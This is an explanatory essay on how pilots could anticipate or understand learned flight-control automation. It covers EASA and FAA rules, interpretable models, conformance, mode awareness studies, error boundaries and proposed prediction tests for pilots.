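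EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers Level 1 (assistance to humans) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming). In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA says that explainability and human-centred design are key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations "and can safely intervene when necessary". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view in the same article. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read literally, that would rule out many deep networks. In its concept paper, EASA accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the black box, and asks applicants to reduce the remaining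 risk.

Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet issued its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until that proposal does so, the existing rules for cockpits and control rooms do not refer to the new explainability requirements.

EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including those whose users are remote or absent. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to train a controller that acts continuously, so that addition is the part of EASA's work closest to learned software that flies the aircraft. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect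 any Level 2 or Level 3A system to be approved before 2035.

The AI Act affects aviation indirectly. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI (Chapter III, Section 2) into account when it makes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. An amending regulation of July 2026 extended that duty to seven more articles of the EU's civil aviation law (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*) and left aviation's own approval and enforcement bodies in charge.

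Article 13 of the Act requires systems to be transparent enough that those who deploy them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Neither article requires a system to give a reason for every output. A manufacturer might meet much of both requirements through documentation and training, which would leave EASA free to decide when a pilot needs an explanation in flight. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context".

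### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) has no counterpart to EXP-10 through EXP-19. It sets out broad principles for showing that AI is safe, one of which is to avoid personifying AI. The FAA wants people to treat AI as a tool for which its designers and users remain responsible. EASA's Level 2B, where a system may negotiate with the pilot, is hard to reconcile with that principle.

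Section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes already requires the operationally relevant behaviour of cockpit equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew to be able to intervene. It also requires the crew to have the information they need for their tasks. A US applicant could presumably justify an explanation display under that last requirement by showing that pilots cannot do some task safely without it.

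Europe has a rule with the same number and much the same content, and EASA considers it a valid starting point for Level 1 systems. Both regulators therefore start by requiring predictable behaviour, and EASA proposes adding explanations as systems gain authority. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA belonged to the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07. The two regulators may therefore converge, though membership does not commit the FAA to adopting the result.

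## The cases for proven performance and for automation that reasons as its operators do

Some people reject the choice between predictability and explanation. They want developers to prove that the automation performs well, train only models that people can interpret, make the automation choose what its operators would choose, or have it give operators evidence instead of recommendations.

### Proof of performance within declared limits

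The argument that tested reliability is enough comes mainly from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. On this view, requiring explanations can harm patients if it leads hospitals to choose a less accurate model. Regulators should instead approve a system for a specific task, after trials against existing practice, and discourage other uses.

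The argument applies to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. Its defenders themselves contrast medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can calculate whether a bridge will hold. Controlling an aircraft's pitch and speed is closer to structural engineering, because engineers have good equations for it, while spotting a distant aircraft in a camera image is closer to medicine, because nobody can write equations for everything the aircraft might look like against cloud.

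EASA and Daedalean chose camera systems for their two joint projects on neural networks, first for landing guidance and then for traffic detection. In the second report, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, treat the ability to ensure correct behaviour on unseen data as the basis for using machine learning where safety is critical. Developers collect data that match the system's requirements, train a model, measure its errors on data kept out of training, and check it again on the aircraft's own hardware. They also try to limit the *generalisation gap*, the difference between the error rate on the training data and the rate on new data. One classical result has the form

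gap ≤ √{[*d* log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*)] / *n*},

where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how varied a set of patterns the model could fit, and the result holds with a probability above 1 − *δ*. Take a million examples and *δ* = 1%. If *d* is 1,000, the gap is at most about 9 percentage points. If *d* is a million, the limit is 83 points, which guarantees almost nothing, and *d* grows with the number of weights.

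Developers can therefore use testing as well. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300,000 faultless trials would support a claim of at most about one error in 100,000. Both methods assume that conditions in service resemble those in the data. They also give averages, so a pilot can't use them to determine whether the system will make an error on a particular landing.

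Cima and colleagues describe the proof of performance as an explanation of the whole system for regulators, designers and investigators, but they still expect operators to use explanations of individual outputs. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* likewise covers explainability alongside *learning assurance*, the name for this development process. The claim that reliability alone is enough therefore goes further than EASA's position.

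### Outside the limits

When a monitor reports that the aircraft has left its operational design domain, the evidence of good performance no longer applies, and the pilot takes over in conditions the developers did not test. A doctor who doubts a program's reading of a scan can usually order another test, but a pilot has to fly the aircraft immediately.

Good performance can make handovers harder for pilots. If a system hands over control once in 2,000 flights, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year would face a handover about once every four years and have little recent practice. Developers could teach pilots how the system tended to fail near its limits during testing, but that would be training them to anticipate its behavior, which the predictability camp already wants. Developers could also make the fallback safe enough to need no pilot, but then there would be no operator to inform.

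Proof of performance can justify putting a system into service, which neither predictability nor explanation can do, but it does not help the person who takes over from the system.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining opaque models when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that a post-hoc explanation can't match its model everywhere, because a perfect explanation could replace the model. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user can't tell which.

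An explanation can even match every output and still cite the wrong factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

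Her alternative is to train a model that people can follow. For a list of if-then rules, the training algorithm looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules).

If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, this method produced three rules based on age, sex and previous offences. They predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suspects that such results are common, because a limited dataset often allows many different models of similar accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one.

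She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. But her examples come from fields such as criminal justice, health care, credit and electricity supply, where a model typically makes one prediction from a table of meaningful facts. A flight controller produces outputs continuously, and each one affects the inputs that follow.

It also has to be small if pilots are to read it in the air. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. A controller that holds altitude could meet this limit by setting the elevator from the height error, vertical speed and pitch angle. However, engineers can already write that controller by hand, and they turn to training to cover a wider range of situations. Six inputs with five bands each give 15,625 combinations. Even if only one in a hundred needed its own rule, the pilot would have about 156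 rules to learn.

Rudin's partial answer is that users needn't read the whole model. A lender's model might contain hundreds of grounds for refusing a loan, but a customer needs to see only one that applied. Similarly, a collision-avoidance system could display "Descend: traffic above, closing, under 40 seconds away". The pilot would know this was the real reason, which a post-hoc explanation cannot guarantee, and could see when it would stop applying. But the pilot would have to know the other rules to predict which would apply next.

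Pilots can misunderstand even conventional automation with readable rules. Engineers could read every rule of the Boeing 777's autothrottle, yet two of Asiana's four instructors could not say which mode would follow when a pilot pulled back the levers. Readable models would probably help pilots less than they would help engineers looking for faults before a system enters service.

Camera systems are even harder, because people can't make sense of a rule about individual pixels. Rudin describes networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with *prototypes*, which are stored pieces of training images. Such a landing system could show the pilot which stored image of a runway marking it had matched. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. Cima and colleagues point out that prototype designs still contain a neural network whose calculations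 a person can't follow.

### Automation that chooses as its operators would

*Conformance* is how closely the automation's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. If the match is close, operators can predict the automation by asking what they would do themselves, a method that Klein and colleagues warned usually fails with automated agents. Operators should also accept its solutions more readily and seldom need to ask for reasons. Conformance could therefore give both camps much of what they want.

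Interviews with pilots offer some support. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot. One said he only checks that the hydraulic pressure reading is in the green range, and doesn't consider whether 270 bar is correct. The same pilot had tried a research prototype that didn't plan ahead, and said he would throw out a co-pilot who behaved like that. Another wanted to know the system's reasons when its conclusion differed from his. These were the opinions of four people, mostly about systems that did not yet exist. Researchers have, however, tested conformance itself in experiments with air traffic controllers.

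A developer could train for conformance by choosing the action *a* that maximises

*J*(*a*) − *λD*(*a*, *h*),

where *J* measures performance, *h* is what the operator would do, and *D* is the difference between the two actions. A larger *λ* brings the machine closer to the operator, usually at some cost in performance. Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same level and must pass five nautical miles apart. A controller might move one of them five miles sideways and back over 40 miles of its route, adding about 1.2 miles to its flight. Moving both aircraft 2.5 miles would add only about 0.6 miles in total. But the controller's solution requires instructions to only one crew, so it is worse only if designers count distance and ignore workload.

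Conformance may also hide errors. In the earlier example of a diversion adviser, 1% of recommendations were wrong, and 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones surprised the pilot. Over 10,000 recommendations, there would be 495 needless surprises and 10 errors that look normal. Training for conformance might reduce the needless surprises to 99. But if the adviser also learned the pilots' blind spots, and only 30 of its 100 errors still surprised them, 70 errors would look normal.

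Developers must also decide whose choices to match. Two controllers may solve the same conflict differently. Software that matches the average will sometimes surprise both, and software that adapts to each will behave differently when the shift changes. A situation that no operator has met may have no established solution to match. A matching solution also does not prove that the machine reached it for the same reason. Like the landing system that relied on a row of hangars, a network that copies controllers' turns may stop matching them when the surroundings change.

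### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, would rather have the machine help people reach their own decisions. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagined two friends. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends the advice, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller thought that most explainable AI resembles Bluster and leads people to fixate on the recommendation or ignore it. In the alternative, which he called *evaluative AI*, the tool may narrow down the options, but the user decides which to examine and sees the evidence for and against each one.

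Miller based this on experts' tendency to start with an intuitive answer and then test it. In a study he cites, the trainee anaesthetists who made the best decisions formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses the *weight of evidence*, which is commonly defined as

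log[*P*(evidence | hypothesis true) / *P*(evidence | hypothesis false)].

Suppose a pilot is considering whether the runway at Lyon will be usable when they arrive. If a forecast of fog precedes 10% of usable arrivals and 40% of unusable ones, its weight is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, which counts against Lyon. If a light crosswind accompanies 80% of usable arrivals and 40% of unusable ones, its weight is about +0.7. The pilot would see both pieces of evidence instead of just a verdict. In experiments on decision support in general, Le and colleagues found that this approach led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the machine than recommendations did, but people were slightly more likely to disregard the machine when it was right.

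Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, apply a similar idea to aviation. Pilots in one of their group's studies said they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Zhang and Reicherts concluded that a finished recommendation makes pilots reason backward from the answer, which takes more effort as the decision gets harder. They prefer *forward support*, which helps with each step toward a decision. For diversions, the hard part is gathering information from many sources, so their group designed a continuously updated table of nearby airports in which AI highlights possible limitations. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested this design with 32 professional pilots.

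Both approaches give pilots reasons, as advocates of explanation want, but the reasons are about the airports rather than the model. A pilot can check a runway closure against the official notice without knowing how the software found it. Pilots also don't have to predict the software's final choice, because it doesn't make one. But they still have to judge what the software leaves out. A pilot may assume an airport with no highlighted problems is safe when the software has missed a problem, and may never consider an airport that the software has filtered out.

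The extra thinking also takes time. Miller doubted that evaluative AI would reduce mental effort, and recommended it for infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. Help that stays close to the user's own thinking can also offer fewer new ideas. In an investment study that Zhang and Reicherts describe, people who received feedback on their own plans built slightly better diversified portfolios, with fewer trades, than people who received recommendations. But participants found that the recommendations gave them more new ideas, and they were evenly split over which they preferred. Likewise, a pilot may need an adviser most when it suggests an airport the pilot had not considered.

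Neither approach suits software that flies the aircraft itself. The software adjusts the elevator too often for a supervising pilot to weigh the evidence for each movement, so the pilot must still anticipate what it will do.

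## Can operators learn to anticipate a controller that has no modes?

A conventional autopilot also moves the elevator continuously, but pilots predict its behavior from its modes rather than trying to predict each movement. It has a limited number of modes, each mode follows one rule, and written conditions determine when the autopilot switches between them. In a climb, for example, a vertical-speed mode holds the chosen rate, a capture mode gradually levels the aircraft off as it nears the selected altitude, and a hold mode keeps it there.

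A pilot can remember this as a small map. If *m* is the active mode and *e* is the next event, such as reaching a certain height or pressing a button, the map gives

next mode = *δ*(*m*, *e*).

With six modes and five kinds of event, the map has 30 entries, many of them "no change". The mode's name sums up nearly everything about the past that affects what happens next, so the pilot can forget the rest. In *The integrated mode management interface*, Hutchins says that managing modes includes understanding them, planning which ones to select, and anticipating automatic mode changes.

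A learned controller has no modes that pilots can use to predict what it will do. How much they lose depends on how well they understand the modes of current automation, and on what else they can use to make predictions.

### Where a pilot's predictions must fail

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann devised a procedure for finding the places where a user's map of a machine is too simple for the job. It compares two diagrams:

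1. Analysts draw the machine's states and every transition between them, including the automatic ones and those that no display shows.
2. They draw a second diagram of what the user knows, taken from the manual, the training and the display.
3. They sort the machine's states into classes that the user has to tell apart to do the task.
4. They start both diagrams together, run every possible event through them, and record each pair of states that results.

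If the machine is in one class while the user's diagram is in another, the user will be wrong about what the machine is doing. Comparing the two also reveals transitions that the diagram leaves out and transitions it includes that the machine cannot make.

For example, suppose the manual says that the aircraft levels off at whatever altitude the pilot selects. During a climb, after the autopilot has begun to capture the selected altitude, an air traffic controller assigns a new altitude slightly below the aircraft's present height, and the pilot dials it in. On some autopilots, the aircraft then keeps climbing and never levels off, because the capture has ended and the aircraft has already passed the new altitude. If the new altitude had been above the aircraft, the autopilot would have captured it normally.

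The pilot's diagram shows one state and one event here, but the machine can produce two outcomes. A user cannot reliably predict what a machine will do when two of its states look the same, but the same event leads from them to results that the task requires the user to tell apart. Someone has to add the missing condition to the manual or the display, because paying closer attention to an incomplete diagram won't help. A computer can find such gaps before the aircraft flies by comparing the diagram with the machine's behavior.

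The procedure needs a list of the machine's states. If a network takes ten sensor readings and analysts divide each into 20 bands, the list has about ten trillion entries, and the choice of bands is arbitrary. The test itself still makes sense for a learned controller because it depends on which outcomes the pilot has to tell apart. A pilot who only needs to know where the aircraft will level off can ignore many differences between flights.

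### How well pilots predict when there are modes

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. Each flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles with conventional automation, then took a test of how they thought the automation worked. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, described the design while working at Boeing.

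According to Sarter's (2024) summary in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, the pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the mode annunciations, in glances averaging 0.4 seconds. Three times during the flight, the researchers displayed a mode that was wrong for the situation. Each time, 10 to 12 pilots looked at the false annunciation, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed the error.

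The false annunciations did not change how the aircraft flew, so the pilots who missed them and relied on altitude and airspeed came to no harm. A mode change in the same flight did have consequences. When the pilots entered a new cruise altitude, the automation switched to VNAV ALT, a mode in which the aircraft does not start its descent by itself. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent should have begun. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT annunciation but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and did not understand why it had not descended.

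This was in effect a prediction test, and most of the pilots failed it. They did not use the available mapping from modes to aircraft behavior, but eye-tracking can't show whether they misread the annunciation or read it correctly without knowing what it implied.

Other studies that Sarter reviewed had similar results. Björklund and colleagues recorded 418 mode changes while 12 professional pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator. For about 40% of the changes, the pilots never looked at the annunciator to verify the new mode. Whether a pilot or the automation had caused the change made no significant difference. In a study of five Boeing 777 pilots, Diez and colleagues paused the simulation and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well. They could say whether some mode was engaged, but not which one. The share of time spent looking at annunciations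 varies between studies, from 4.7% in an Airbus A340 simulator to about 12% in a NASA study that counted a look by either pilot, so the 2.5% figure does not apply generally.

Pilots can also lose track of a mode when it changes by accident. In a report printed by Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a DC-9 captain described how the first officer was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot from altitude hold into climb. Light turbulence hid the slow climb, and the crew found out when the altitude alerter sounded, with the aircraft 250 feet too high.

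Pilots therefore seem to anticipate the automation mainly from the aircraft's movement and from procedures they have learned. Mumaw thought pilots build up "a limited repertoire of automation procedures" without a mental model they can reason from. He wanted them to have a "simple but complete" model, including why each mode exists and when to use it.

Losing modes would matter less to pilots in the air than the manuals suggest, because a learned controller would remove labels that pilots seldom look at and leave the altimeter and airspeed indicator where they are. Instructors would lose more, because they can now correct a mistake about VNAV ALT with one sentence that is true on every flight.

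### Levelling off without a written rule

An invented example illustrates what pilots could still predict. Two aircraft are climbing at 1,500 feet per minute towards a selected altitude of 5,000 feet. One has a conventional autopilot that starts to level off 300 feet below that altitude, because its lead in feet is 20% of its vertical speed in feet per minute. The other has a learned controller that starts anywhere from 180 to 520 feet below, depending on the aircraft's mass, the wind and its energy (its speed and height combined).

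| What the pilot wants to know | Conventional autopilot | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Where will the aircraft level off? | 5,000 feet | 5,000 feet |
| Where will it start to level off? | 4,700 feet | Between 4,480 and 4,820 feet |
| When does an unchanged climb mean a fault? | Above 4,700 feet, with 12 seconds left | Above 4,820 feet, with about 7 seconds left |
| What if it is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute? | It starts at 4,600 feet | Unknown without more tests |

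The pilot of an aircraft with the learned controller can still predict where the manoeuvre will end, and can predict where it will start to within 340 feet. That uncertainty gives the pilot about five seconds less warning if the controller fails to level off. It could also cause needless interventions, because a pilot used to a 300-foot lead might see the aircraft start to level off at 4,480 feet and conclude that it would settle at the wrong altitude.

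Suppose instructors then discover that with a heavy aircraft and a tailwind, the controller always starts to level off between 400 and 520 feet below the target altitude. In those conditions, a pilot can treat an unchanged climb above 4,600 feet as a fault, with 16 seconds left. Knowing this range gives the pilot more warning than the conventional autopilot does, without any change to the controller.

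In Degani and Heymann's terms, a pilot doesn't need to know about mass or wind to say where the aircraft will level off, but does need to know about them to decide whether a climb through 4,750 feet is a fault, because two flights with the same vertical speed can call for different answers.

The figures of 180 and 520 feet are only the shortest and longest leads that testers happened to see. Even if 3,000 test climbs produced no shorter lead, one could still occur as often as about once every 1,000 climbs. The conventional rule doesn't have this uncertainty unless the equipment breaks.

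### Learning where a system goes wrong

Operators can get by with less than a full account of how a system behaves if they know when not to rely on it. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define this kind of mental model as a function

*m*: *x* → {T, F},

which records, for each input *x*, whether the person trusts the system to get it right. People build it up over many interactions, and an update that changes where the system fails can make it out of date. In *Beyond Accuracy*, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues called the limit between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it does not its *error boundary*. They studied how people's mental models and the joint results depend on whether the boundary is simple to describe and whether the system errs consistently inside it.

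A landing system that fails more often can be safer to supervise if pilots can predict its failures. For example, one hypothetical system fails whenever the sun is low and directly behind the runway, which happens on 2% of landings, and another fails on 1% of landings with no pattern that anyone can find. Pilots of the first system can avoid every failure by landing the aircraft themselves when the sun is in that position, but pilots of the second have no way to know which landings to take over.

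*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) notes that earlier work tended to find better team performance when people perceived their AI agents more accurately. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a user study that planted failures in AIs that fought battles in a strategy game. One AI stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants with better mental models knew when to switch the AI off and could work around its faults while it was on, for instance by luring enemies out of that corner. The study suggested that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better team-mate.

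This supports the predictability camp, but the researchers wrote the planted faults as short rules that players could discover. A trained network's own errors may have no short description. When choosing between candidate networks, developers can consider how easily people can describe each one's failures, but they may have to give up some accuracy.

### Learning from examples and from goals

People can also try to infer a system's objective. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never studied AI. Participants watched an agent trained by reinforcement learning play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quarters of the map. Participants predicted which one it would choose and said why, then saw its choice.

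The agent estimated the future score *Q* that each action *a* would bring in situation *s*, and took the action with the highest total. The researchers had trained it to keep separate estimates for six kinds of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*).

After each decision, one group saw these parts as bars showing the gains and losses the agent predicted for each option. A second group saw maps showing which features of the scene most affected the estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

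At the end of the study, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen the bars. Only eight participants noticed the flaw that the agent had learned to give too much weight to penalties for harming its own side, and all eight had seen the bars.

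The accuracy of participants' predictions varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. When the agent made a choice that went against people's intuitions, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At three other decisions, the people with both explanations made the worst predictions and those with none made the best. Some people with both tried to take account of everything they had seen, while those with none used a simple rule, such as "it attacks whatever has the lowest health", which happened to work. Although participants had eight minutes for most decisions, the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for all the other groups together.

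These results give little support to either side. The explanations helped people describe the agent but didn't make them reliably better at predicting it. People who only watched the agent didn't learn to predict it either, and predictable choices need the least supervision. Fourteen decisions in a two-hour session is very little practice compared with a pilot's training, and the participants were students playing a game. Accuracy also depended so much on the situation that the study could not rank the groups on prediction overall.

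A more recent experiment found that people can learn to predict a trained system, and that some explanations help more than others. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 465 participants images along with an image classifier's outputs, then asked them to predict its outputs for new images. They compared their own explanation method with two established ones. Each group's score was its average accuracy divided by that of a baseline group. On a task with huskies and wolves, the baseline group improved from 66% to 70% over three sessions. People shown explanations from ACE, one of the established methods, scored 1.01, so they predicted almost exactly as well as the baseline group. On otters and beavers they scored 0.96, slightly worse than the baseline. The new method scored higher than both established methods in all three tasks, and the difference was statistically significant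 in two.

The classifier gave one answer per image, with no time pressure, and its answer did not affect the next input. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well operators can anticipate a controller in flight. But it does show that a detailed, plausible explanation can fail to improve people's predictions, which is a reason to measure how each display affects operators' predictions.

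### Keeping some of the modes

Designers could keep conventional modes and train only the software that operates within them. People would still write the logic for switching between modes, so analysts could check it with Degani and Heymann's procedure.

A written limit could also restrict what the network does inside a mode. In the invented example, a rule might force every capture to begin between 250 and 350 feet below the selected altitude. The pilot would then have ten seconds' warning of a failure instead of seven. But on flights where training had favoured a lead of 180 or 520 feet, the aircraft would level off less well than it could have without the rule.

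This is probably the most practical remedy for ordinary flying, where designers already know which modes they want. It helps less when they can't list the situations in advance. It also keeps the problems that modes cause. The crew of Asiana 214 and most of the 747-400 pilots misunderstood modes whose rules engineers had written down.

### Finding rules in a trained network

Engineers can also leave the network as it is and fit a readable model to its behaviour. They run the network through many simulated flights, record its inputs and outputs, and train a decision tree to predict the outputs from the inputs. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the aircraft weighs more than 60 tonnes, to reach an output. If the controller has a memory, engineers can instead fit a finite automaton, which can be drawn as a diagram of states and transitions. The states would in effect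 be modes that nobody designed, and engineers could then compare the diagram with the pilot's.

A tree that is four yes-or-no questions deep has at most 16 endings, which a pilot could learn. A tree ten questions deep has up to 1,024. The larger tree can follow the network more closely, but it is too big for a pilot to use in a cockpit. Engineers measure the match by *fidelity*, the share of decisions on which the tree and the network agree. Even at 99% fidelity, with one decision per second, they would disagree about six times in a ten-minute approach. Those disagreements may be concentrated in unusual situations, where the pilot most needs a correct prediction.

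Engineers can reduce this problem in two ways. If the tree flies well enough, they can install it in place of the network, so that the description matches the controller exactly. Rudin also prefers readable models, though for a different reason. Otherwise, they can make the tree predict a range instead of an exact output, which may be all the precision a pilot needs. For example, the prediction "Heavy aircraft with a tailwind: starts 400 to 520 feet below" is wrong only if the lead falls outside that range.

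### Choosing what to show in training

Practice flights can teach pilots what a controller does, but instructors have to choose which flights to show. If they pick at random, most will be uneventful. A *policy summary* is a short selection of situations meant to represent how a trained controller behaves. One way to choose them is to look for the moments when the choice of action matters most, using the measure

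*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where the maximum and minimum are over the actions available in situation *s*. A large value means that the best action would score far better than the worst.

This would pick out an escape from rising ground, which pilots should see. It would probably miss a capture that starts 520 feet below the selected altitude, because starting 300 feet below would have scored almost as well. But the early capture is the one that might lead a pilot to intervene. Instructors could instead ask a group of pilots to predict the controller's behaviour on a large sample of flights, and build the summary from the flights the pilots got wrong. They would also need to say how often each kind of behaviour occurs, or their students might come to expect rare behaviour.

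Mumaw's reasons why pilots struggle to learn about automation on the job also apply here. Pilots get too little feedback about the system's state and have no teacher with them, and complex behaviour can look inconsistent. He favoured desktop simulator exercises in which the trainee picks the right automation for a task, does the task with guidance, and then discusses the wider lesson.

### A test that pilots could take

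In a *forward simulation test*, people predict a system's next output from its inputs, and researchers score their accuracy. Geng and colleagues used one for images. Not every study that asks for predictions is such a test. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people predicted the next actions of agents playing StarCraft II, but the purpose was to get them thinking before they wrote their own explanations. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a design that collects both predictions and satisfaction ratings. Researchers should treat these as separate measures, since a pilot may like an explanation without learning anything from it.

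A test for flight automation could work as follows:

1. Researchers take a conventional autopilot and a learned controller that fly equally well, and assign airline pilots at random to three groups. One group practises with the conventional autopilot. Another practises with the learned controller. The third flies the same learned controller for the same total time, but spends part of that time on the reasons for its decisions.
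2. They stop the simulator at chosen moments. The pilot has five seconds to say what the aircraft will do in the next 30, and how sure they are.
3. The moments include routine flying, situations in which other pilots have guessed wrong, and situations that did not come up in training.
4. Some flights contain a planted fault, such as a capture that starts too late. The researchers count the faults that pilots catch and the normal flights that they wrongly interrupt.
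5. The pilots return some months later and take the test again.

The scoring should give no credit for predicting the obvious. A suitable measure is

skill = 1 − (pilot's average error) / (average error of a simple guess).

If the learned controller's leads are spread evenly between 180 and 520 feet, someone who always answers "350 feet" will be wrong by 85 feet on average. Skill is measured against that baseline, so a pilot with an average error of 34 feet has a skill of 0.6. A pilot who does no better than the baseline has a skill of zero, even if they feel confident.

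Researchers could run most of this in an ordinary simulator. Test pilots could do a version of it in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that trained agents have flown with safety pilots on board.

If the pilots who only practised with the learned controller did as well in unfamiliar situations as those who also learned its reasons, the predictability camp would be right that familiarity is enough. If the pilots who knew the reasons did better, instructors should teach them, but the result wouldn't settle whether a display should show those reasons in flight. If both groups did poorly and the pilots with the conventional autopilot did clearly better, that would be a strong argument for keeping modes. However, the pilots with the conventional autopilot might not do clearly better, given how the 747-400 pilots handled VNAV ALT.

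## Do fixed weights make a learned system predictable?

Pilots can get used to a learned controller only if it behaves the same way from one flight to the next. Developers usually try to ensure this by freezing the model, which means fixing its weights after training and before installation. People often use "deterministic", "stable" and "predictable" interchangeably for such a model, but these are different properties. A deterministic system, such as the Boeing 777's autothrottle, always gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state. In a stable system, small changes in input cause only small changes in output. Engineers can check both properties without a pilot, but they need one to check predictability.

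A frozen model can be deterministic and stable but still unpredictable. Suppose that only the aircraft's mass affects how far below the selected altitude the invented controller starts to level off, and that this lead grows by 10 feet per tonne, from 180 to 520 feet. The same mass always gives the same lead, and a small change in mass changes it only slightly. But if the aircraft's mass varies by 34 tonnes between flights, the lead varies by 340 feet, and a pilot who hasn't learned the connection with mass can't say where in that range the aircraft will begin to level off.

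Pilots can also manage without any one of these properties. A controller whose weights kept changing might still level off at the selected altitude every time. Another might add a random hundredth of a degree to each elevator movement, which nobody in the cockpit would notice. Automation that obeys the US speed limit of 250 knots below 10,000 feet changes its target speed abruptly at that altitude, but pilots know the limit and expect the change. Variation makes prediction harder when it is large enough to matter and pilots can't connect it with anything they know.

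### What regulators get from a frozen model

Freezing the weights gives regulators a finished system to examine. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes *learned AI*, which developers train offline and keep static in operation, from *learning AI*, which keeps changing in service. Developers can establish the safety of learned AI during design. They may use data from service to train a new version, but must then establish that version's safety too. Learning AI has no final version to approve, so the safety case must cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification.

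The same document describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic", which conflates two properties. It later calls for testing tools suited to the "stochastic nature of AI".

EASA's guidance also assumes that developers train a model offline and freeze it before approval. Its objectives for *learning assurance* then ask for evidence that freezing alone can't provide:

- *Reproducible training.* The European Defence Agency defines reproducibility as the degree to which the same inputs and engineering process give the same or similar results. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that fail on different landings. Pilots fly with only one of them, but they may meet something like the other after an update.
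- *Stability.* This covers both the training algorithm, which should produce a similar model if the training data change slightly, and the trained model, whose output should change little when its input does.
- *Robustness.* The model should keep performing adequately in adverse conditions, including unusual cases near the edge of its operational design domain.

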